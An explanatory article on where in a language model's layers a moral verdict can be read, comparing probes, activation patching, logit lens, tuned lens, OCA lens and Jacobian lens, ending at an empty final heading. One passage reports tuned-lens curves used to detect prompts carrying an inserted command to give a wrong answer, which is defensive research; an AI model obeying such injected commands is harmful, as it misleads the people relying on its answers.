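# At which layer a language model's moral verdict can be read, and how the logit lens and tuned lens affect the answer

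## What a moral verdict is inside a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. To get a moral verdict from a model, researchers often give it a sentence about an act that stops just before the judgment, or a question that calls for Yes or No. If the model gives more probability to "justified" than to "wrong", or to "Yes" than to "No", that preference counts as its moral verdict on the act.

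The model arrives at this preference in stages. It passes the text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model and around 80 in some large ones, and turns only the last layer's output into word probabilities. So one can ask at which layer the verdict takes shape. Reading a verdict at an earlier layer, such as layer 15, requires some method for interpreting that layer's output. The answer therefore depends partly on the method, and two methods can point to different layers.

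### From the prompt to the next word

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) opens with the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" as an example. A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we can treat each of the eight words as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list that may contain several thousand numbers.

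The layers then change these vectors. The vector that a model holds at one token after one layer is the *hidden state* (many papers say "residual stream"). Each layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head mixes information from the hidden states of the current token and the earlier ones, in proportions that it computes afresh for every prompt, which is how information about "dying child" can reach the token "morally". The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the hidden state; each adds something to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as

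hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is everything the layer adds. The last hidden state is therefore a running total: the vector from the initial lookup plus the contribution of every block along the way.

Information travels only forward through the text, so "Stealing" never receives anything from "child". Only the last token of the prompt, the *final position*, can receive information from all eight words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the next-word prediction depends solely on the last layer's vector at that position, so anything that affects the verdict must reach it by then. Liga and colleagues measured some of this transfer of information in ten attention heads in each of 14 models, chosen for their effect on moral answers. At the final position, these heads put a median of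 28% of their attention on the words "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head. They also attended more than the average head to the words that made the act better or worse.

The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding*, a matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary, then turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each word. To get the logit of "wrong", the model multiplies each entry of the vector by the matching entry in the column for "wrong" and adds up the products. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum over the whole vocabulary.

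### Turning the preference into a number

The obvious score for a Yes/No question is the difference between the two answers' logits. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses logit(Yes) minus logit(No) at the final position. A score of 0 means the two words are equally probable, and +1 means "Yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "No".

An unfinished sentence has more possible next words, so Liga and colleagues add up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", "justified", "right" and "good", and subtract the total for 14 condemning words. Their score, S, ranges from −1 to +1.

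A single score is hard to interpret without something to hold it against, so both teams compare versions of a prompt. Liga and colleagues use minimal pairs, two phrases that differ in one to three tokens and call for different judgments. Changing "for" to "from" makes such a pair out of the stolen medicine. With invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Approving words | Condemning words | All other words | Score S |
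|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing medicine **for** a dying child is morally | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Stealing medicine **from** a dying child is morally | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

The *verdict gap* is the difference between the two scores, 0.10 − (−0.60) = 0.70.

A weakness of S is that it depends on how much total probability the answer words receive. If every approving and condemning probability in the table shrank to a tenth of its value, with the remainder going to "complicated" or to a comma, the gap would fall to 0.07, although the ratio of approval to condemnation would stay the same. Taking the logarithm of that ratio avoids this. The logarithm of 0.35/0.25 is 0.34 and that of 0.05/0.65 is −2.56, which gives a gap of 2.90 before and after the shrinking. The difference between the two words' logits has the same property, because softmax divides the exponentials of both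 logits by the same total.

When Liga and colleagues left the word "morally" out of the prompt, the small model Llama-3.2-1B gave evaluative words only 2 to 16% of the probability. Adding two priming sentences, about a sunny day at the beach being good and a flat tire being bad, raised this share to between 31 and 63%. The team switches to the logarithmic version for prompts where the answer words remain improbable.

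Subtraction also removes any constant bias towards one answer, because the bias affects both versions of a prompt equally and cancels out of the gap. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, the main model in *Decoded but Unused*, is heavily biased towards "No", and even abstract retellings of the dilemmas scored about −8 on average.

### A preference among words

A verdict in this sense is a preference among words, and it can change for reasons that have little to do with the act being judged. In a yes/no question, a model can use the same token to endorse the proposition, produce the word "yes" and pick the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects by asking ten frontier models about the same dilemmas in crossed forms, which varied whether the question was about approving or opposing, whether yes or no came first, and whether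 the answers were labelled yes and no or with the neutral letters A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, showed a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Of this, 0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 a bias towards the option printed last, while bias towards a particular verdict was close to zero.

The models were more consistent when they rated the same courses of action on numerical scales. Logically equivalent forms got similar ratings, and the models' free-text decisions agreed well with those ratings (median correlation 0.87). The problem therefore comes largely from the yes/no format. Huang tested commercial models only through their outputs, but the warning also applies to anyone who reads a verdict from a single token.

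The choice of answer words also matters inside the model. In 10 of the 14 models, removing the output of Liga and colleagues' ten heads shrank the gap on moral pairs more than removing any of 20 random sets of heads did. This was true in only 6 models when the choice was between "Option A" and "Option B", with no evaluative word in the prompt or the answer. The heads also don't seem to be specific to morality, since they accounted for the same share of the effect for rude remarks and risky shortcuts as for moral wrongs.

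None of this settles whether a model holds moral beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Measuring a verdict gap can help test use if researchers also intervene on the model, and coherence if they repeat the measurement over many rewordings. Accuracy is harder to test because it presupposes an agreed answer to the moral question.

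A paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, performance means producing appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Verdict scores measure performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the risk of measuring only performance, which it calls the facsimile problem. A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, and knowing the layer at which "wrong" overtakes "justified" would not rule that out.

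### Comparing layers and models

Layer numbers are hard to compare between models with different numbers of layers, so researchers use *relative depth*, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 25 of 34 has a relative depth of 0.74, close to the 0.78 of layer 63 of 81. The depth at which classifiers do best can still differ between models of similar size. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers that read ethical frameworks from hidden states did best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B, but at layer 17 of 81, a relative depth of 0.21, in Qwen2.5-72B.

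A second comparison is between two stages of the same model. A *base model* has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. An *instruction-tuned model* is the same model after further training to follow instructions and converse, often using human ratings of its answers. The two share an architecture, tokeniser and pretraining, so a difference between them points to the later training. Liga and colleagues gave their instruction-tuned models plain text without the usual chat format, so their results describe how those models complete a sentence, which may differ from how they answer a user.

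### Three ways for a verdict to be there

The verdict is certain at the output, where the model's probabilities can be read directly. At layer 15 of 34, the model has not yet produced probabilities, and 19 more layers will add to the hidden state, partly with information from other tokens. Any claim that the verdict has formed by layer 15 therefore depends on the method used to read the hidden state at that layer.

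One way to read a verdict is with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states from many prompts to predict a label such as acceptable or unacceptable, and then test on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the hidden states correlate with the labels. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it gives no evidence that the model uses this information for its prediction. Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe, which can learn the task itself.

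Another way to read the verdict is to use a lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into next-word scores. The simplest lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to that state.

In *activation patching*, researchers change the model's hidden states or component outputs instead of only reading them. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy a hidden state or one component's output from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers finish. If a patch from the "for" run into the "from" run raises the score in the table from −0.60 to −0.25, it has recovered 0.35 of the 0.70 gap between the two runs' scores, or half of it.

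These tools test different things, so they can give different results, as a toy case shows. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and at some middle layer the permissible act gives (3, 0) and the impermissible act gives (−3, 0). Suppose also that the answer direction, which is the unembedding column for an approving word minus the column for a condemning word, is (0, 1), and ignore normalisation.

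The verdict is *decodable* at this layer because a probe can read it from the sign of the first entry. It is not yet *expressed* in the direction of the answer words. Both states score 0 along that direction, so a lens that applies the unembedding directly would show no gap between them. Whether the verdict is *used* depends on the later layers. If one of them adds a third of the first entry to the second, the states become (3, 1) and (−3, −1), which creates a gap of 2, and patching the middle layer would change the answer. If no later layer uses the first entry, the probe is still perfectly accurate, but the verdict has no effect on the answer. A verdict can also be expressed without being used, if a middle layer writes in the answer direction and a later layer cancels what it wrote.

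Something similar to the toy case happens in real models. Konrad and colleagues trained a probe that could tell sympathetic from condemning retellings of the same event in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, yet the model's Yes-minus-No score was practically the same for both. In the instruction-tuned version, the retelling changed the score.

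## Reading a verdict early with the logit lens

The simplest lens is the logit lens. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. As Belrose and colleagues recount, decoding GPT-2's hidden states with the model's own unembedding gave word probabilities that moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The formula is

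logitsₗ = W_U · norm(hₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. These are the model's own last two steps, applied early. The multiplication works at any layer because, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out, hidden states have the same number of entries throughout the stack.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The article shows results from layer 15 upward. In the lower layers shown, the top-scoring words are vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

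### From word scores to a verdict

A moral verdict needs only two of these scores. Write W_U[Yes] for the vector that the unembedding holds for "Yes" (a row of the matrix in this notation, a column if one writes the matrix the other way round). The logit of "Yes" at layer l is then W_U[Yes] · norm(hₗ), and subtracting the logit of "No" gives

logitₗ(Yes) − logitₗ(No) = (W_U[Yes] − W_U[No]) · norm(hₗ)

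The bracket on the right is a direction that is the same for every prompt and layer. The verdict reading is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with this direction. *Decoded but Unused* reads verdicts this way and calls the bracket the judgment direction.

In this formula, the score depends only on the hidden state's component along the judgment direction. The state may have thousands of entries, but anything at right angles to that direction adds nothing, so two prompts could produce very different states and still get the same score.

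The logit lens takes little computation. One run of the model produces the hidden states for all layers, and each reading takes one more matrix multiplication. The lens needs no labelled examples or training. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that this avoids the standing objection that a probe may itself learn the task.

The logit lens can be checked at the last layer, where it performs the same calculation as the model and so must reproduce the model's real output. A mismatch would point to a bug, such as normalising the last state twice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which investigates why instructions to avoid a word backfire, ran this check on every prompt.

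The logit lens can show that a verdict is readable at a given layer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, therefore classes the lens as correlational, not causal.

### What the lens takes for granted

The model's real output depends on hₗ plus everything the later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it shows exactly what the model would predict if every remaining layer did nothing.

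That is the right question for some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens to a trained alternative because it examines how close each hidden state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, not what the state would become after more processing. The logit lens is a good measure of whether a verdict is expressed in the direction of the answer words.

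The logit lens can show everything a hidden state contains only if every layer uses the same coordinates as the output. This is plausible because layers only add to the hidden state, so a model has no general need to re-encode what is already there, but nothing enforces it. A model could rotate all its vectors at layer 10 and rotate them back at layer 30 without losing information or changing its answers, and the logit lens would produce gibberish for the 20 layers in between.

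Real models show a milder version of this. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B. These matrices record how strongly the entries vary and which of them vary together. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the covariance in later layers. With those two removed, the matrices became gradually less similar as the distance between layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the final one.

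The additions that the lens leaves out can also be large. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 70B relative to the hidden state it was added to. The contributions dropped sharply near the middle of the network and stayed small after that, except in the last few layers. So in this model, a reading from the first half omits a lot of computation, and even a fairly late reading omits the larger contributions of the last few layers.

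Normalisation causes another problem. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the length of the hidden state often grows by several orders of magnitude between the first layer and the last. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes this growth to the updates that layers add to the state. An update that points in the same direction as the current state, or at right angles to it, makes the state longer. For example, adding a vector of length 4 at right angles to a state of length 3 gives a state of length 5.

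Normalisation does not fully correct this, because rescaling every state to a standard size also changes how much each component counts. Suppose an early layer writes 2 units in the judgment direction and no later layer changes them, while the whole state becomes ten times longer. After normalisation, those 2 units count for a tenth of what they did, so the lens curve falls even though the model has removed nothing. The final normalisation also has learned weights that suit the last layer's states and may not suit earlier ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* acknowledges this mismatch but still uses the final normalisation, as does most work with the lens.

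Finally, an early state may hold information other than candidates for the next word, such as which word the model has just read or that the passage describes a theft. This information can strongly affect the verdict without resembling "Yes" or "No".

### No reading where there is information

These failures can produce two opposite errors. In the first, the lens shows no verdict even though the hidden state contains the information that will decide it.

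A variant of the earlier toy model keeps the middle-layer states (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the answer direction (0, 1), but its later layer adds 0.8 times the first entry to the second. Ignoring normalisation, a probe on the first axis of the middle layer reads 3 for the first state and −3 for the second, while the logit lens reads 0 for both. At the output, the gap between "Yes" and "No" is 2.4 for the first state and −2.4 for the second. A plot of the lens readings would show two identical flat lines that split at the later layer. The model first expresses its verdict at that layer, but it already distinguishes the two acts at the middle layer.

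Nadaf looked for this failure of the logit lens in six real models, on 12 simple tasks such as giving a word's antonym or past tense. He averaged the hidden states from prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for prompts without them, and added the difference to the final position of a new prompt. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this steering got the model to answer correctly more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens on unsteered runs had the right answer among its top ten words in at most 10% of cases at every layer. In only three combinations, the logit lens showed the answer but steering could not produce it.

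Successful steering does not prove that the answer was already in the unsteered state, because the added vector could have caused later layers to compute it. In a more direct follow-up test, a small nonlinear probe recovered the answer from the hidden states in five of the ten combinations, so the logit lens had missed an answer that was present. In the other five, none of the decoders Nadaf tried recovered the answer, and it remains unknown whether the states contained it.

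A logit-lens curve can be flat even where a model's internal states differ. *Framing Matters* (2026) used the logit lens on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to compare cases in which rewording a decision problem flipped the model's choice with cases in which it did not. The gap stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply in the last few. The paper takes this to suggest that framing leaves the models' intermediate semantic representations unaltered. That does not follow, because the toy model gives the same flat curve even though its middle states differ by 6 on the first axis. The conclusion might still be true of those models, but supporting it would take a probe or an intervention. In *Decoded but Unused*, probes trained on Gemma-3-4B detected the framing of a moral story at layers where the lens showed almost no gap.

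### A lean where there is no verdict

The opposite error is seeing a preference that is an artifact of the misaligned coordinates. Belrose and colleagues documented this error in models from 2021 and 2022, on which the logit lens did much worse than on GPT-2.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Nostalgebraist had noticed this problem with the GPT-Neo family in 2021 and tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones before it, which partly helped. In BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top-scoring word in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next word. A verdict score from such a layer would mostly compare how "Yes" and "No" relate to the last word of the prompt.

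The team also measured how much the lens favours some words regardless of the text. They averaged each word's lens probability over a large sample and compared it with the word's average probability in the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of averages, which is zero when they are identical, was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

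Belrose and colleagues conclude from this that part of the movement in GPT-Neo's lens readings has nothing to do with the prompt. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict, because the observer could then profit by betting against them. GPT-Neo's readings move predictably away from the favoured words, so a lens curve should not be read entirely as the model reaching a decision.

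Some of this lean can come from a constant. In GPT-2, the final step adds a fixed bias to each word's score, whatever the hidden state is. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that this bias correlates with how common a word is (r = 0.656). Removing it changed the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910. If "No" had a larger bias than "Yes", the lens would show a condemning lean even for an empty hidden state.

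A constant lean cancels out of the verdict gap, but a lean that varies with the prompt does not. Suppose the toy model's middle layer uses the second axis for an unrelated feature, such as the sentence's tone, so that the permissible act gives (3, −1) and the impermissible act gives (−3, 1). The lens then reads −1 and +1, a verdict gap of −2. If a later layer erases the tone and adds 0.8 times the first entry, the output scores are 2.4 and −2.4, a verdict gap of +4.8. Anyone relying on the lens would wrongly report that the model's verdict first favored the impermissible act and then reversed.

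An early lean can also come from the model itself rather than the coordinates. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a trained lens that corrects for the coordinates. They still found that Pythia-6.9B, when asked whether a text was positive or negative, on average ranked "positive" first until the last layer. This looks like a real default in the model, but it is little evidence about the particular text. A moral verdict could have a similar default towards one of its answers.

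The logit lens failed on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, but few people now study those models, and the lens is still used on newer ones. It works best in late layers. In Nadaf's experiments, answers generally became readable only around layers 28 to 32, while steering worked best at layers 2 to 8. The usual remedy is to translate the hidden state into the output's coordinates before decoding it, as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens do. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicates the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. According to the review, the paper claims that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can find intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but that the Jacobian lens is better at it.

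### Logits or probabilities

The curve depends on the score even when the lens and the hidden states are fixed. The logit lens produces logits, which one can subtract directly or convert to probabilities first. The score S that Liga and colleagues use subtracts probabilities, so it shrinks when the answer words get little probability, which is common at intermediate layers. Gupta and colleagues found, with their trained lens, that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked words at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with 33% at the output.

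The two scores have an exact relation. Let T be the total probability of all the answer words, and d the logarithm of the ratio of approving to condemning probability. Then

S = T · tanh(d/2)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when d is 0. The preference d can therefore be strong while S stays close to zero, simply because T is small. Some invented readings for one prompt:

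| Layer | Probability of all answer words (T) | Log-ratio (d) | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 0.00015 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.015 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

S and d give different pictures of the same hidden states. The verdict appears suddenly between layers 20 and 28 in a plot of S, but a plot of d already shows it at layer 12, after which it weakens.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* plots the probability of a forbidden word across the layers of a 28-layer model. The curves for the different conditions overlap near zero up to layer 21 and then separate, and the paper concludes that the conditions do not differ meaningfully in the early layers. A probability plot cannot establish that, because it hides differences between very small probabilities. If the word's probability were one in a million in one condition and one in ten thousand in the other, the two curves would look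 identical, although the word's logits would differ by about 4.6 (taking the rest of the distribution as fixed).

The logarithmic score, d, has the opposite weakness. Any two words have some difference in logits at every layer, and d counts that difference in full even where neither word is a likely output. Logit scores are therefore less likely than probability scores to miss an early preference, but more likely to show a meaningless one. Plotting T next to d helps to tell these cases apart, since it shows how much of a rise in S comes from a change of preference and how much comes only from the answer words becoming more likely.

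## Translating the hidden state first: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens multiply the hidden state by a matrix meant to convert it to the last layer's coordinates, then decode it as the logit lens does. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. The AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues.

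Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix to predict the model's final output from the hidden state, but they get the Jacobian lens's matrix by measuring how small changes to the state affect the output. A state can predict an output without influencing it, so the two lenses can disagree about the same layer.

### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues got from the logit lens to the tuned lens in two steps. Setting the later layers' additions to zero works badly if those layers add something similar on every prompt, such as a push towards common words, so the team put a constant vector bₗ in place of the zero. They then added a matrix Aₗ to undo the drift of coordinates between layer l and the output. The formula becomes

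logitsₗ = W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Each layer gets its own matrix Aₗ and constant vector bₗ, while the model's normalisation and unembedding stay unchanged.

To train the map, researchers run the model on ordinary text and compare two sets of next-word probabilities at every token: the model's final ones, p, and the lens's, q. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

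KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The divergence is large when the lens gives little probability to words that the model finds likely. Training changes Aₗ and bₗ step by step to reduce the average loss and leaves the model itself alone. Belrose and colleagues started from the identity matrix and a zero constant, which is the logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. This took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

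The lens is trained to match the model's own output, without moral labels. Unlike training a probe on labelled acts, this does not reward picking up a moral distinction that the model's answers do not reflect.

In the toy model of the previous section, the logit lens reads 0 for the permissible act's middle-layer state (3, 0), although the later layer, which adds 0.8 times the first entry to the second, turns it into an output score of 2.4. If the vocabulary contained only "Yes" and "No", the model would give "Yes" a probability of 92% and the logit lens would give it 50%, a divergence of 0.59 bits. Training can remove this divergence by putting 0.8 in the lower left corner of A:

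A · (3, 0) = (1·3 + 0·0, 0.8·3 + 1·0) = (3, 2.4)

The lens then reads 2.4 at the middle layer for the permissible act and −2.4 for the impermissible one, as it should.

### What the 2023 tests found

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the actual next word. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models, and also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it removed most of the logit lens's bias towards particular words. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same advantage in Mamba and RWKV, two designs without the transformer's attention.

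The tuned lens could still predict well by using features that the model itself doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output. They erased each direction in turn by setting the state's component along it to its average value, then measured how much the lens's output and the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's.

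"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested whether changing the hidden state shifts the lens output and the model output in the same direction. The test, run on Pythia 160M, replaced the state's components along the ten most important directions with components from an unrelated text. The two outputs shifted in more similar directions at later layers, and at every layer the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Agreement was weakest in the early layers, where a claim about an early verdict would need it most.

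One of their applications comes close to a verdict curve. Pythia 12B answered multiple-choice questions, some of which contained an inserted command to print a wrong answer. For tasks with two possible answers, the team recorded the difference between the answers' log-probabilities at each layer. On SST-2, a sentiment task, one detection algorithm scored 1.00 at separating normal from manipulated prompts using the tuned-lens curves and 0.61 using the logit-lens curves, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A lens trained on general text can therefore give an informative curve for two particular words. The curve may still be inaccurate at individual layers, because a detector works just as well if the lens distorts all curves in the same way.

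A tuned lens also still works after some further training of the model. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. The same lens can therefore be used to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

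### Frequent words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens when they found very common words among the top predictions at Pythia-6.9B's first layer. About 80% of these first-layer predictions had changed by the output. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later, because the early layers have not yet gathered enough context.

At the same layers, the logit lens ranks mostly rare words at the top, so the team had to rule out that the tuned lens itself was producing the frequent words. First, they compared each word's average probability at an early layer with its average probability at the output. The tuned lens matched the output closely, while the logit lens gave common words far too little probability. Second, they retrained the tuned lens after cutting the weight of the token "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the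 second most common top prediction in the early layers.

The second test makes it unlikely that the lens favours "the" only because the loss gives common words more weight. The first test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would match those averages perfectly.

Gurnee and colleagues found something close to such a lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the matrix Aₗ was practically the identity, and removing the constant bₗ made the tuned lens's output almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicted better at these depths only because of bₗ, which is the same for every prompt. If this is also true of Pythia, the frequent words at early layers reflect which words are common in general, and little of what the model has computed from the prompt.

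For moral verdicts, this mostly affects scores for single prompts. The constant nearly cancels in a verdict gap, but not exactly, because the normalisation comes after it and may rescale the two states differently.

### Predicting an answer the model has not reached

A correlated feature is harder to deal with, because it can produce a large verdict gap. Suppose the toy model's later layer ignores the first entry of the state and instead copies the verdict from another token, adding 2.4 for the permissible act and −2.4 for the impermissible one. The first entry is still 3 in one case and −3 in the other, perhaps because it records whether the passage's tone is friendly or hostile.

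The tuned lens is trained on the same data as before, with (3, 0) paired with an output of 2.4 and (−3, 0) with −2.4. Training therefore produces the same matrix, and the lens again reads 2.4 at the middle layer. But the verdict has not yet reached the final position, and reversing the first entry there would leave the answer unchanged. Li and Janson (2024) warn in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a trained map may, as here, pick up on features that predict what later layers will bring in from other tokens.

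Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that the model answers with "red" by first working out "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. They attribute this to the lens using early signals to predict what kind of word is coming, then outputting the most likely word of that kind. Similarly, a tuned lens might predict "wrong" from a state that represents only "theft", before the model has taken the dying child into account.

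Training on general text creates another difficulty, which follows from the loss. If T is the total probability that the model gives to two verdict words, the part of the divergence that depends on the ratio between them is

T · KL(p_pair ‖ q_pair)

where p_pair and q_pair are the probabilities of the two words after rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the model prefers "wrong" to "justified" by 80 to 20, while the lens has them at 50 to 50. The divergence within the pair is 0.28 bits. On a moral prompt with T = 0.6, this adds 0.17 bits to the loss. In ordinary text, where T might be 0.001, it adds 0.0003 bits. A lens can therefore imitate the output very well on average and still get this contrast wrong.

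Researchers can train the lens on text from the task itself, but it is then more likely to learn the task's shortcuts. In what it calls an exploratory check, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) did this with yes/no reading questions and found little change from its logit-lens results.

Gupta and colleagues checked their lens against an intervention in which they copied the final-position state from a run on a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice knowledge question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of four models, the switch came at about the depth where the valid options first filled the tuned lens's top ranks.

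The exception was Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the switch too late because near-misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter took up some of the top ranks. Even in the other three models, the experiment tests only when the model's output narrows to a set of possible answers. It does not test whether the lens finds the right layer for the choice between those answers, which is what matters for a moral verdict.

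### Keeping the later layers but cutting off the other tokens

Li and Janson propose the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, which decodes a state without training a matrix. It runs the later layers but replaces the output of each later attention block at the final position with a constant. The feed-forward blocks still process the state as usual. Li and Janson train the constants to keep the result as close as possible to the model's normal output.

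The OCA lens tests whether the final position already holds enough information to produce the answer. If a feed-forward block in the original toy model adds 0.8 times the first entry, the lens still runs that block and recovers 2.4 from (3, 0). If attention instead copies the verdict from another token, the lens blocks the copying and gives both acts the same score, so it avoids the tuned lens's false early reading.

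On GPT-2-XL, the prediction loss of the OCA lens fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. When Li and Janson erased directions in the state, the OCA lens also tracked changes in the model's real output better than the tuned lens did at all layers. Their 2024 paper tested only GPT-2 models. The method has a drawback for layer studies because it still runs the remaining feed-forward blocks. A positive reading at layer 15 shows that the final position has the information needed for the verdict, but a block at layer 25 may combine that information.

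### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in output entry i per unit of change in input entry j, for very small changes. In the original toy model, raising the first entry of the middle state by 0.01 raises the second entry of the last state by 0.008, so the Jacobian's entry in row 2 and column 1 is 0.8. The Jacobian has 1 and 0 in its top row and 0.8 and 1 in its bottom row. Multiplying it by (3, 0) gives (3, 2.4), the correct result, which the trained matrix also gives.

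The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens give different readings when the later layer copies the verdict from another token. A small change to the first entry then has no effect on the output, so the derivative is 0, and so is the Jacobian lens's reading.

In a real model the derivatives differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

Here t is the position of the state at layer l, and t′ is that position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens of general text. The result is one matrix for each layer, which the lens uses in the same way as before:

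logitsₗ = W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens has no constant term that could raise the scores of frequent words, apart from any bias in the model's own final step.

Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens covers both the next word and words the model may say later. "Wrong" may score highly at the final position because such states often lead to "wrong" a sentence later, in an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also says that the logit lens and tuned lens mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens describes how a state influences the output. A verdict is a preference about the next word, so the Jacobian lens measures something slightly different.

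Researchers must also choose where the derivatives end. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass the text through the same layers several times. It found that a lens aimed at the final state did not work as a readout, and had to aim it at other states. The version of the model also matters. The ready-made lens for Gemma came from the base model, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies AI agents that yield to a majority, computed a new one for the instruction-tuned version.

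### The evidence for the Jacobian lens

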